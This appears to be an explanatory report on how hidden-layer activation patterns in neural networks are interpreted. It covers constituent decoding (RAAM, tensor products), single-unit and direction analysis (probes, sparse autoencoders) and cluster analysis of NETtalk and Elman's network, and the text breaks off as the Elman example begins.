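# What hidden-layer patterns represent: input constituents, clusters, nearest neighbours and the problem of context

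## What a hidden layer is and what it means to interpret one

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Connectionism is a movement in cognitive science whose members hope to explain intellectual abilities with such networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry sorts the units into input units, which receive information, output units, where the result appears, and hidden units in between. The people who build a network usually decide what its input and output units stand for. An input unit might stand for the letter *c*, and an output unit for a feature of the sound /k/.

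Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, points out that neither the input nor the desired output specifies what state a hidden unit should be in. Training adjusts the connections until the network produces the right outputs, and the hidden units end up in whatever states make that possible. Anyone who looks inside the trained network finds lists of numbers and has to work out what, if anything, they represent.

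### From an input to a point in space

Each connection carries a weight, which is a positive or negative number. A unit takes the activity of every unit that feeds it, multiplies each by the weight on the connection, and adds up the products. It then adds a constant of its own, the bias, which sets how easily the unit comes on. In many of the classic networks the unit passes this total through the logistic function,

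s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

a smoothed step. Large negative totals give an activity near 0, large positive totals an activity near 1, and a total of exactly zero gives 0.5.

For a network with one hidden layer, the whole calculation takes two lines:

h = s(Wx + b)

y = s(Vh + c)

Here x is the list of input values, W is the table of weights from input units to hidden units, and b is the list of the hidden units' biases. The result h is the hidden pattern, the list of activation values that the hidden units take for one input. Many authors call it an activation vector. V contains the readout weights, which connect the hidden units to later units, and c contains the later units' biases. The two lines together are the forward pass.

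A small task shows why a network can need a hidden layer. Hinton considers a network with two input units that should output 1 when its inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. No choice of two weights and a threshold can do this if the inputs connect directly to the output, but two hidden units are enough. Suppose both hidden units receive each input with a weight of 10, and the first has a bias of −5 and the second a bias of −15. The first then turns on if at least one input is on, and the second only if both are. If the output unit receives the first with a weight of −10 and the second with a weight of 10, and has a bias of 5, it turns on exactly when the inputs are equal.

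| Input | Hidden pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.99 |

A hidden pattern with two values is a pair of coordinates, so every input maps to a point in a square. That square is the network's activation space, which has one axis per hidden unit. A layer of 150 units has an activation space with 150 axes, which is impossible to draw, but the geometry is the same.

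The output unit divides the square of hidden activations in two. Its total input is −10h₁ + 10h₂ + 5, which equals zero along the line h₂ = h₁ − 0.5. The output is greater than 0.5 above this line and less than 0.5 below it. The line is called a decision boundary; with three hidden units it becomes a plane, and with more a hyperplane. No straight line separates the two "equal" corners from the two "different" ones in the original square of inputs, but the hidden layer moves the corners so that a straight line can separate them.

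Boundaries of this kind are soft, meaning that the output changes gradually across them. In *Content, Context and Connectionist Networks*, Niklasson and Boden (1999) give an example with two units feeding a logistic output unit through weights of −3.7 and 9.4, with a bias of −3.2. They use a pair of input units, but the algebra is the same for a pair of hidden units. The boundary is roughly the line y = 0.34 + 0.39x. The output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 across a strip about 0.43 wide, which is a large part of a square with sides of length 1, so many points produce intermediate outputs.

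The table also shows that the inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 produce the same hidden pattern, so no later unit can respond to the difference between them, though losing this information does no harm in this task.

### Local and distributed representation

The most obvious way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations* (1986), call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, many units code each item and each unit helps to code many items. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that local schemes are easier to interpret, because the theorist knows what each unit stands for. But they add that the feeling of understanding this gives is often illusory if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interactions.

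Without added constraints, training tends to produce distributed representations. The standard illustration is NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to read English text aloud. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, NETtalk developed two characteristic patterns of activity across all its hidden units, one for consonants and one for vowels, rather than a separate unit for each.

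A geometric result from Hinton and colleagues partly explains why single units are hard to label. Suppose each unit responds to anything within a broad zone of a space of possible features, and the zones overlap heavily. The accuracy with which the whole layer represents one feature is then proportional to n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units, r the radius of the zones and k the number of dimensions. For a feature with six dimensions, such as an edge at some position and orientation in depth, doubling the radius makes the layer 32 times more accurate, even though each unit becomes less specific. An accurate label for one of these units would be something like "an edge somewhere in this large region", because only the intersection of all the active units' zones specifies the feature precisely. The advantage depends on features being sparse, since the same units respond to several features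 at once when many are close together.

Removing a unit to see which errors result doesn't help much either. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to map 20 letter strings onto 20 arbitrary "meanings" through a layer of 20 intermediate units, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing any one of those units typically caused slightly more errors on several words, whereas a local scheme would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

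Hinton argues that whether a representation is "local" or "distributed" depends on the relation between the wiring and the language used to describe it, not on the wiring alone, and he blames much confusion on people overlooking this. His family-trees network, for example, learned facts about 24 people in two families, one English and one Italian, and all the information about the input person had to pass through six hidden units. No unit stood for a particular person, such as Colin, but one came to encode nationality, another generation, and another the branch of the family. The same six activations are therefore a distributed representation when described in terms of individual people, and a local one (at least for some of the units) when described in terms of nationalities and generations.

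It helps to distinguish the bearer of content from the content itself. The bearer may be a single unit, like the one for nationality, a pattern, like the six values the network produces for Colin, or a region of activation space, like the part where NETtalk's patterns for consonants fall. The content is what an interpreter takes the bearer to represent, which in these examples is being Italian, Colin, and being a consonant, respectively. Identifying a clearly defined bearer does not establish what it represents.

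### Networks that feed back their own patterns

Once training has stopped, a network that simply runs the forward pass given above produces the same hidden pattern every time it receives the same input. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, studied a design in which this no longer holds, the simple recurrent network. It has an extra bank of units, one for each hidden unit. After every step the network copies its hidden pattern into this bank, and at the next step the bank feeds the hidden layer alongside the new input:

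h(t) = s(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b)

The copying connections have a fixed weight of 1. The weights U, from the bank back to the hidden layer, change during training like any others.

Elman tried it on a relative of the two-input task. The network received a stream of bits, one at a time, in which every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. Its job was to predict the next bit. After 600 passes through a stream of 3,000 bits, its average error dropped at every third bit, the only one that can be predicted, and stayed high elsewhere. The network could not have done this from the current bit alone, because the correct prediction after a 1 in second place depends on the bit before it. One of its two hidden units was highly active during runs of identical bits, and the other was highly active when the bits alternated. Elman notes that networks which receive both bits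 at once find a different solution. Hidden units can therefore need quite different labels in two networks that compute the same function.

When the inputs are words, a hidden pattern always reflects the context as well as the word. Elman trained a larger network, with 150 hidden units, to predict the next word in simple sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words. Each occurrence of *man* produced its own token pattern, which depended partly on the preceding words. To get one pattern per word, Elman took the mean of its token patterns, the averaged pattern. He wrote that it is incorrect to speak of the hidden patterns as word representations in the conventional sense, because they also reflect prior context.

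Like Elman's network, a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, gives each word or word fragment a hidden pattern that varies with the text before it. But a transformer draws directly on the patterns at many positions at once, while Elman's network has only a copy of its previous state. A transformer also repeats this operation through many layers, so one word has a stack of hidden patterns.

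### Three things people mean by context

The word "context" has at least three meanings in this field, and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

Elman uses "context" to mean the surrounding input, which is whatever else is in the current input or came before it. NETtalk also has context in this sense. It pronounces the middle letter of a seven-letter window, so the *c* in *cat* and the *c* in *city* have different neighbours and can get different hidden patterns.

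Niklasson and Boden use "context" differently. For them, a network's only context is its training set, or more exactly the relations among items that the set expresses. This report calls this the training context. In the family-trees network, for example, each person had a separate input unit, so every pair of people was equally similar at the input. After training on 100 of the 104 facts about who was related to whom, the network gave similar hidden patterns to similar people, and it got the remaining four facts right. The similarity between patterns came from the training facts, so with a different set of facts, the same input unit for Colin would have led to a different pattern.

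The third sense is downstream use, or what later parts of the network do with a hidden pattern. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. Training can change only the weights on the outgoing connections, so that the same pattern for chimpanzees has new effects. It can also change the pattern itself, which is usually harder to work out. This alters how similar the pattern is to others, and so how the network will generalise later.

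For surrounding input there is a formal definition. Turney, in *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features*, gives the intuition with a thermometer. A high temperature is a sign of illness, but heavy exercise also raises temperature, so diagnosis is fairly simple among people who have just slept, or among people who have just exercised, and harder when the two groups are mixed. The exact version comes from Turney, in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*. A feature is primary if knowing it alone changes the probability of some class. It is contextual if it changes that probability only in combination with other features. Now take a primary feature X₁, a contextual feature X₂, and some set S of the remaining features, possibly empty. X₁ is strongly context-sensitive to X₂ if, for some values and some class Y,

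p(Y | X₁, X₂, S) ≠ p(Y | X₂, S) and p(Y | X₁, X₂, S) ≠ p(Y | X₁, S).

Each of the two features has to add information that the other does not supply. In Turney's numerical example, the probability of class 1 starts at 0.5. Learning that X₁ = 1 lowers it to 0.44, so the better guess is class 0. Also learning that X₂ = 1 raises it to 0.53, so the better guess becomes class 1. Learning only that X₂ = 1 leaves the probability at 0.5.

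The definition is stated only in terms of probabilities in the data, but it helps explain what hidden units are for. Hinton and colleagues describe a toy language of three-letter strings made of *w* or *l*, then *i* or *e*, then *g* or one other letter. Only *wig* and *leg* are words. If all eight strings are equally common, a final *g* raises the chance of a word from a quarter to a half, while an initial *w* leaves it at a quarter. So *g* is primary, *w* is contextual, and *g* is strongly context-sensitive to *w*. With one unit per letter, no set of weights lets a single decision unit pick out the words. Suitable weights exist if the network also has one unit for the pair *wi* and another for the pair *le*.

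### Two ways to read a hidden pattern

One way to interpret a hidden pattern is to say that it represents the parts of its input. This constituent reading is natural for recursive encoders, which are networks that encode a whole phrase or list as one pattern. Another way, the distance-based reading, is to measure how far the pattern is from other patterns, and then either group nearby patterns through cluster analysis or list the pattern's nearest neighbours.

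Even the network with two hidden units poses some trouble for both the constituent reading and the distance-based reading. On the constituent reading, the pattern 0.99, 0.01 can show that exactly one input was on, but not which one. On the distance-based reading, the pattern for "both off" is closer to the pattern for "one on" (about 0.99 away) than to the pattern for "both on" (about 1.40 away), yet "both off" and "both on" lead to the same output.

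## Reading a hidden pattern by the constituents of its input

The two-unit network could lose the information about which input was on because its task did not require it. The constituent reading looks much stronger for a network whose whole task is to reproduce its input. The computer scientist Jordan Pollack built such a network, usually called RAAM. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory* (Pollack, 1988) describes how it packs a whole tree or list into a single hidden pattern.

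### Packing a tree into one pattern

A RAAM has a compressor and a reconstructor, which learn together. The compressor turns two patterns of equal width into one pattern of that same width, and the reconstructor learns to reproduce the original two from it. If each pattern has k values, the network has 2k inputs, k hidden units and 2k outputs. Because the compressed pattern is as wide as one input pattern, it can go back in as an input and be combined with another pattern.

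Pollack's example is the grammatical structure of a sentence such as "The old man walked to the shop". Its tree is ((D (A N)) (V (P (D N)))), where D stands for determiner, A for adjective, N for noun, V for verb and P for preposition. The network builds the tree from the bottom up in six steps. R(AN) is the hidden pattern for the phrase (A N), and the other patterns are named in the same way.

| Inputs | Hidden pattern | Target outputs |
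|---|---|---|
| A and N | R(AN) | A and N |
| D and R(AN) | R(DAN) | D and R(AN) |
| D and N | R(DN) | D and N |
| P and R(DN) | R(PDN) | P and R(DN) |
| V and R(PDN) | R(VPDN) | V and R(PDN) |
| R(DAN) and R(VPDN) | R(DANVPDN) | R(DAN) and R(VPDN) |

To get the sentence back, the reconstructor splits the last pattern in two, splits each half again, and stops whenever it reaches a word class.

During training, the codes for the word classes stay fixed, but the R patterns start out random and change whenever the weights change, so the network is trained on targets that keep moving. Pollack has no proof that this process settles down, but he argues that the patterns for the smallest phrases stabilise first, because their constituents never change, and that the patterns built from them can then stabilise in turn. The network is trained to unpack only one level of a tree at a time, so small errors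 at the top could ruin everything below when a whole tree is unpacked. To guard against this, Pollack required each value of a reconstructed R pattern to fall within 0.05 of its target. For the word classes, whose codes contain only zeros and ones, 0.2 was close enough.

Pollack's first experiment used seven trees and a network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and 20 outputs. The seven trees, together with the phrases inside them, required 15 different R patterns. Pollack argued that if the decoder can turn a vector back into a good facsimile of the tree, then the vector "must be representing" that tree. This is appealing because the interpreter can decode one pattern and get its precise content, down to the last leaf, without looking at any other pattern. The interpretation can also fail, since a pattern might decode into the wrong tree.

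The patterns also held information beyond their constituents. When Pollack sorted them by phrase type, patterns of the same type resembled one another, although the network was not given the types. The third hidden unit separated sentences from everything else, and the fifth seemed to pick out adjective phrases. The phrase ((D N) (P (D N))), as in "the house on the hill", is a noun phrase, but by these measures its pattern belonged with the sentences. Pollack's explanation is that, like the sentences, it never appeared inside a larger phrase in the training set. So its pattern partly reflected its context in the training trees. Decoding the pattern would not reveal this, because the decoder still recovers the correct constituents.

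Recovery also gets harder as a network has more to store. Hammerton (1998), in *Exploiting Holistic Computation*, studied the Sequential RAAM, which takes in a list one item at a time, and tested its patterns by adding noise to one unit at a time. In one network trained on 20 sequences, 10% noise caused no decoding errors. In another such network trained on 130 sequences, 1% noise caused a few errors when added to any one of eight units. Differences that small can evidently change what is decoded when many patterns share the same space.

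Pollack anticipated an extreme version of this. A network that compresses two values into one has to fit a curve through points in a square, and the curve gets more convoluted as the number of points grows. In the limit, he notes, nearby points no longer have similar contents. The network could then recover both values exactly, even though a pattern's neighbours would be no guide to its content.

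In *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, Pollack reports that the small network, which could pack seven trees, could represent only 32 new ones. He found them by combining patterns and checking whether the result decoded correctly, and he admits that most were silly. One sensible exception was a noun phrase with two prepositional phrases attached, like "the house on the hill by the river".

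### Adding up fillers and roles

RAAM learns its own method of packing, but the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky devised one that people can check with pencil and paper. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. The string *ab* has two roles, first position and second position, and their fillers are *a* and *b*.

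Each filler and each role gets its own pattern. To bind a filler to a role, the scheme uses one unit for every pairing of a filler unit with a role unit, and sets its activity to the product of those two units' activities. The resulting pattern is the tensor product, written f ⊗ r. The sum of these tensor products represents the whole structure.

Suppose *a* has the pattern (1, 2) and *b* has the pattern (3, 1). The first position has the pattern r₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and the second has r₂ = (0.8, −0.6). Two filler units and two role units give four binding units.

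| | Filler 1, role 1 | Filler 1, role 2 | Filler 2, role 1 | Filler 2, role 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* ⊗ r₁ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| *b* ⊗ r₂ | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Sum, for *ab* | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Someone who has only the last row can find out what came first by taking its inner product with r₁, one filler unit at a time:

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The answer is (1, 2), which is *a*. The same sum with r₂ gives (3, 1), which is *b*.

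This works perfectly because the two role patterns are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero. If second position instead has the pattern (1, 0), its inner product with r₁ is 0.6. The pattern for *ab* then becomes 3.6, 0.8, 2.2, 1.6, and extracting the first filler gives (2.8, 2.6), which is *a* plus 0.6 times *b*. This contamination is called crosstalk. Smolensky proves that each wrong filler is added with a weight, relative to the correct filler, equal to the inner product of its role with the role being queried, divided by the squared length of the role being queried.

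Smolensky shows, however, that another set of numbers will recover each filler exactly as long as the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here that set is (0, 1.25), and multiplying and adding as before gives 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, which is *a* again. Whether a pattern yields a clean answer therefore depends on the decoder as well as the pattern. Two role units allow only two independent role patterns, so a string of three letters needs a third unit to avoid interference.

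The constituents that even a perfect decoder finds depend on how the input is divided into roles, which Smolensky calls a role decomposition. As an alternative to numbered positions, he defines each letter's role by its neighbours, so that in *aba* the *b* fills the role "between *a* and *a*". David Rumelhart and James McClelland used roles like this for the sounds in their network that learned English past tenses, where the neighbouring sound is usually what matters.

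Each choice of roles fails to distinguish some inputs. If the roles are numbered positions, the patterns for *ab* and *cd* have the same sum as the patterns for *ad* and *cb*. Defining roles by the right-hand neighbour distinguishes these sums. But roles defined by one neighbour on each side cannot distinguish *aaa* from *aaaa*, because the additional *a* fills a role that another *a* already fills. Reading a pattern by its constituents therefore requires first deciding what counts as a constituent, and the activations do not determine that choice.

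### Do the parts have to be there?

Many philosophers thought that recovering the parts was not enough. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn issued the best-known challenge in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They accept that connectionist networks have states that represent things, but they say the networks lack a language of thought, a system of representations with grammatical structure, in which the meaning of a whole depends on its parts.

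Their main argument starts from the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if the first thought is a kind of sentence with separate symbols for John, for loving and for Mary, because whatever assembles that sentence can also assemble the second. If each thought is instead a pattern with no parts, a network might be capable of one and not the other, and the fact that people can think both needs further explanation.

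Classical theorists hold that a complex representation must physically contain its parts, as the written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that one could build such a symbol system out of connectionist units. They say the network would then describe the machinery the mind runs on, as a wiring diagram might, and the theory of cognition would still be classical.

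This leaves connectionists either failing to explain systematicity or conceding that they have merely implemented their opponents' theory. The philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for a way to avoid both. His *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) is an early contribution to the dispute, and he became known for distinguishing concatenative from functional compositionality. In a concatenative scheme, the whole contains its constituents, as a written sentence contains words. In a functional scheme, reliable general procedures build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole, but the parts need not occur in it.

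RAAM is functional in this sense because no stretch of the ten numbers in R(AN) is the code for A. The tensor product above is also functional, because neither (1, 2) nor (3, 1) appears as a stretch of its four values, 3, −1, 2, 1.

However, the distinction between the two is less sharp than it seems. If first position has the pattern (1, 0) and second position has (0, 1), the binding units for *ab* take the values 1, 3, 2, 1. The first and third values represent *a* and the second and fourth represent *b*, so each letter has its own units. This scheme is concatenative, yet it carries the same information as the other one, and a simple rotation turns each into the other. Smolensky points out that if a network's units only add up weighted inputs, local and distributed versions behave identically, with a few qualifications. Only nonlinear units, such as logistic units, break the equivalence.

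With different weights, a later unit could respond to *a* in the rotated version of *ab* in any way it could in the concatenative version. So, at least for linear networks, it is too hasty to object, as a classical theorist might, that functional constituents can't explain why a network treats related thoughts alike because a constituent that isn't there can't cause anything.

Pollack offers some evidence from a nonlinear network. He trained a larger RAAM, with 16 hidden units, on structures like (THOUGHT PAT (KNEW JOHN (LOVED MARY JOHN))). It could represent all 16 facts of the form "X loved Y" for four possible values of X and Y. He then trained a second network to turn the pattern for "X loved Y" directly into the pattern for "Y loved X", without unpacking it and swapping the names. After training on 12 of the 16 facts, the second network got the other four right. Functional compositionality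 should make this possible. Still, the test is tiny, and four of the 16 facts (John loved John, and so on) are the same in both directions.

Later work made this kind of result look less robust. Hammerton's thesis is about holistic computation, in which a network operates on all the constituents of a structure at once, as Pollack's second network does. Hammerton tried to recreate an experiment by David Chalmers in which networks transformed whole sentences, and concluded that the Sequential RAAM is less effective for this purpose than it had first appeared. He also proved that suitable weights exist for networks with 20 or more hidden units, which suggests that at least part of the difficulty is in finding them.

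Nobody clearly won the philosophical debate. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models proposed as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, including Pollack's and Smolensky's, and says it was generally unclear whether they were answers. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argues that the standard networks, as researchers were using them, could not demonstrate a strong form of systematicity, and that the choice between concatenative and functional constituents was not the critical issue. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* defends Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against several critics before rejecting it on different grounds, but adds that their conclusion might still be true. Pollack declared in 1988 that compositionality was settled but systematicity was not, which seems about right if "compositionality" means the functional kind.

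The concession matters more than the dispute for interpreting hidden patterns. If functional constituents count, a pattern can represent (a, b) even though nothing in it looks like *a* or *b*. The only evidence that it does is that a decoder can recover *a* and *b* from the pattern, which doesn't show that the network uses them.

### Reading single units as properties of the input

The parts recovered so far have been whole words, letters or phrases, but a hidden pattern might instead break down into smaller parts. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposes that the activities of individual units correspond to "subsymbols", features finer than the concepts people consciously use, which connectionists often call microfeatures. On this view the units are the constituents, and reading the pattern requires finding which property of the input each unit stands for.

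István Berkeley and four colleagues interpreted hidden patterns this way in 1995, in a network that classified simple arguments. Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* explains what they found. The network had 14 input units, 10 hidden units and 3 output units. It received 576 short arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", and had to classify each by type and as valid or invalid. The hidden units were "value units", which respond most strongly to one level of total input and less to levels above or below it.

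After training, the researchers froze the weights and presented all 576 arguments again. They plotted each hidden unit's activity on every argument along a line and looked for clusters, which they called bands. They then checked what the arguments in each band had in common. A band had a "definite feature" if some input unit had the same value for every argument in it, or if two input units always matched or always differed.

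| Arguments in the band | Mean activity | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.03 | The connective is "or" |
| 192 | 0.11 | The connective is "if ... then" |
| 192 | 0.82 | The connective is "not both ... and" |

Unit 8 therefore detects the connective, and its three bands divide the arguments exactly. Berkeley says that it was not typical. No short phrase describes what hidden unit 3 responds to. For that unit, 456 of the 576 arguments fell into a band near zero that had no definite features. In a band of 86 arguments near 0.99, the first variable matched the conclusion and the second variable matched the second premise. A further 12 arguments, with activity around 0.81, shared these two features and also had "or" as their connective, a negated first variable, and no negation in the second premise or the conclusion.

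The combination of bands was more informative than most individual bands. All valid arguments of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" (modus ponens) produced the same combination across the ten units. Together, the features of those bands gave almost exactly the textbook rule, except that they included no check that B was negated in both the premise and the conclusion or in neither. The check was unnecessary because the restricted training set contained no arguments in which it mattered. A logician would have included it when labelling the pattern, but that label would have been wrong for this network.

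Berkeley takes these results as a prima facie case that connectionist networks are symbolic systems, because the activity of unit 8 denotes a connective. But as he acknowledges, some theorists also require symbols to combine into larger structures, which is a version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's point.

The method can find only a constant value or a relation between two input units, so a band whose members share only a relation among three or more inputs will count as having no definite features. For unit 8, the mean activities for "or" and "if ... then" differ by just 0.08, while both differ from the mean for "not both" by more than 0.7. An analyst can easily separate all three bands, but a later unit would need a large weight for the difference between "or" and "if ... then" to affect it much.

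### Directions in place of units

Large language models have thousands of hidden units per layer, and most of these units are hard to label because they respond in the coarse, overlapping way that Hinton and colleagues described. Researchers who read hidden patterns by the constituents of the input now look for directions in activation space instead. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each hidden unit, and the inner product of a hidden pattern with this list measures how far the pattern extends in that direction.

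A linear probe looks for a direction that matches a property chosen in advance. The researcher collects hidden patterns from inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, leaves the network as it is, and trains one additional logistic unit to distinguish them:

p = s(w·h + c)

Here h is the hidden pattern, w is the direction, c is a constant, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the input has the property. In the two-unit network from the previous section, a probe with w = (10, 0) and c = −5 detects whether at least one input is on, but no probe can detect whether the first input is on, because the hidden layer has lost that information.

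A failed probe can also mean that the information is present in a form the probe can't read. For example, a linear probe on that network's two inputs could not detect whether they are equal, which is why the network needed a hidden layer. A probe can also succeed when the layer doesn't represent the property. In a space with n axes, a linear probe can fit any assignment of two labels to n + 1 patterns, provided that no three of them lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. With a layer of 4,000 units, it could fit labels assigned to 4,001 inputs by tossing a coin. A probe should therefore be judged by its accuracy on patterns that were not used to train it.

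A probe differs from the decoder in Pollack's RAAM because it is added after the network has finished learning, so the hidden patterns did not form to suit the probe. In RAAM, the encoder and decoder learned together, and the hidden patterns formed partly to suit the decoder.

A probe can only look for what somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild the hidden patterns of the first as sums:

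x = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

In this equation, x is the hidden pattern and b is a constant pattern. Each dᵢ is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each aᵢ is the amount of that direction in x. There are usually many more directions than hidden units, but for any one pattern nearly all the amounts should be zero. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the amounts. In practice, the reconstruction normally leaves some error that no direction accounts for.

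The equation closely resembles Smolensky's sum. But in his scheme the theorist chooses the fillers and roles and knows what each product stands for, while a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the patterns alone, and someone has to interpret them afterwards.

The penalty can determine which constituents a pattern is found to have. Suppose a network has two hidden units, b is zero, and the learned directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The pattern (1.2, 1.6) is exactly 1.2 of d₁ plus 1.6 of d₂, a total of 2.8. It is also exactly 2 of d₃, which has the lower penalty because its total is lower. So if d₁ means "French" and d₃ means "legal text", whether the pattern has "French" as a constituent depends on a preference for short descriptions, which may be a good one but comes from the method and not from the network under study.

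Crosstalk also returns, because three directions cannot all be orthogonal in a space with two axes. In general, there cannot be more orthogonal directions than hidden units. The inner product of d₁ with the pattern (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2, even though the shorter sum contains no d₁. An autoencoder has to learn to suppress such false signals, typically by setting an amount to zero unless the evidence for it passes a threshold.

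Researchers label the directions last, usually by collecting the inputs on which some aᵢ is highest and asking a person or a language model what they have in common. Berkeley's unit 3 shows how this could produce an incomplete label. Anyone who looked only at its strongest responses would see the 86 arguments near 0.99 and label the unit correctly for those, but would miss the 12 at 0.81 and the extra conditions they share. The equation also requires each direction to have the same label in every input in which it takes part. This is a substantial assumption, and Smolensky's example of coffee, whose features change with its container, was an early reason to doubt it.

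## Cluster analysis of hidden patterns

Cluster analysis groups whole hidden patterns by similarity, whereas probes and sparse autoencoders break each pattern into parts. The result is usually a tree diagram, or dendrogram, on which similar patterns share a branch. Cluster analysis became a standard tool for connectionists in the late 1980s because it can give an intelligible picture of a layer whose individual units are hard to label.

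### Building the tree

The analyst freezes the weights of a trained network, runs a set of inputs through it, and records the hidden pattern for each. A program then measures the distance between every pair of patterns, usually the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their values. The program merges the two closest patterns into a group, calculates that group's distance from each of the others, and then merges the two closest patterns or groups. It repeats this until all the patterns belong to one group. Statisticians call the method agglomerative because it builds groups from single patterns.

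A linkage is a rule for measuring the distance between two groups. Average linkage takes the mean of all the distances between a member of one group and a member of the other.

Suppose a layer with two hidden units produces five patterns: A (0.1, 0.2), B (0.2, 0.2), C (0.8, 0.9), D (0.9, 0.7) and E (0.5, 0.5). Average linkage merges them as follows.

| Step | Merge | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with B | 0.100 |
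| 2 | C with D | 0.224 |
| 3 | E with A and B | 0.462 |
| 4 | A, B and E with C and D | 0.777 |

At the third step, E is only slightly closer on average to A and B than to C and D. It is 0.5 from A and 0.424 from B, a mean of 0.462, and 0.5 from C and 0.447 from D, a mean of 0.474.

The height at which two branches of the tree meet is the distance at which the groups merged. Cutting the tree at a height of 0.6 leaves two groups, and cutting it at 0.3 leaves three, with E on its own.

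The procedure does not label the branches, so the analyst does this as the last step. Each tip carries the name of the input that produced the pattern, and the analyst looks for something that the inputs on each branch have in common. If A and B came from vowels and C and D from consonants, E would look like a vowel. But if E moves slightly, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.52), its mean distance becomes 0.475 from A and B and 0.461 from C and D, so it joins the consonants instead. The final merge happens at almost the same height as before, 0.778, and the new tree does not show how close E came to joining the vowels.

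The choice of linkage can matter as much as a small change in a pattern. Complete linkage uses the largest distance between members of the two groups. With E in its original position, that distance is exactly 0.5 for both groups, so the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. Ward's method, which chooses the merge that adds least to the squared spread within groups, also produces a tie. All of these methods produce a tree from any set of points, including random ones.

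### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, used cluster analysis to study NETtalk. The network has 203 input units in seven groups of 29, one group for each letter in its window. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units represent features of a speech sound, such as whether it is voiced, and the other five represent stress and syllable boundaries. The version Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed had trained on 1,000 common English words until it chose the right sound for 95% of the letters.

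Typically about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for a given letter. A few were easy to label, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg suspected that the layer was organised mainly by pairings of a letter with a sound, such as *c* pronounced as /k/. For each of the 79 pairings in the training words, they averaged the hidden patterns from every occurrence. They then clustered the 79 averages using complete linkage.

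The tree completely separated vowels from consonants. The vowel patterns grouped by letter, so the various sounds of *a* were together. The consonant patterns grouped more by sound. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, give the example of /p/ and /b/, which differ only in voicing and had very similar patterns.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and the researchers could not match units in one network with units that did the same job in another. Yet the three trees had the same main branches. This is an advantage of clustering over labelling single units. Shuffling the hidden units changes which unit does what but leaves every distance between patterns the same, so two networks can share a tree even if no unit in one does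 the same job as the same-numbered unit in the other.

The split between vowels and consonants also fits NETtalk's behaviour. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a version on a child's transcribed speech, it first produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After training, it rarely confused a vowel with a consonant.

It is less clear how much of this the network learned on its own. In the output code that Sejnowski and Rosenberg designed, nearly every vowel turns on a unit for vowel height (high, medium or low), and ordinary consonants do not. The hidden layer had to produce these codes, so some separation of vowels from consonants was likely. The finer groupings are more informative, because neither the input code for letters nor the output code for sounds determined that vowels would group by letter and consonants more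 by sound.

Averaging also kept the tree from showing whether the *c* in *cat* had a different pattern from the *c* in *cot*, because both had gone into the same average. Nor could the tree show whether a letter's position in the word mattered more than its sound. Churchland and Sejnowski mention that Rosenberg went on to study the patterns from individual inputs.

### Nouns and verbs in Elman's network

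Elman examined both average hidden patterns and the patterns for individual occurrences in his word-prediction network. A program wrote 10,000 sentences of two or three words by filling in templates. One template was a noun for a person, a verb of eating and a noun for a food, which could give "woman eat cookie". Elman joined the sentences without breaks into a single stream of about 27,500 words.

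The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units. Each of the 29 words had its own input unit, and two were spare, so the inputs did not encode that *cookie* was more like *bread* than like *chase*. The network went through the stream six times.

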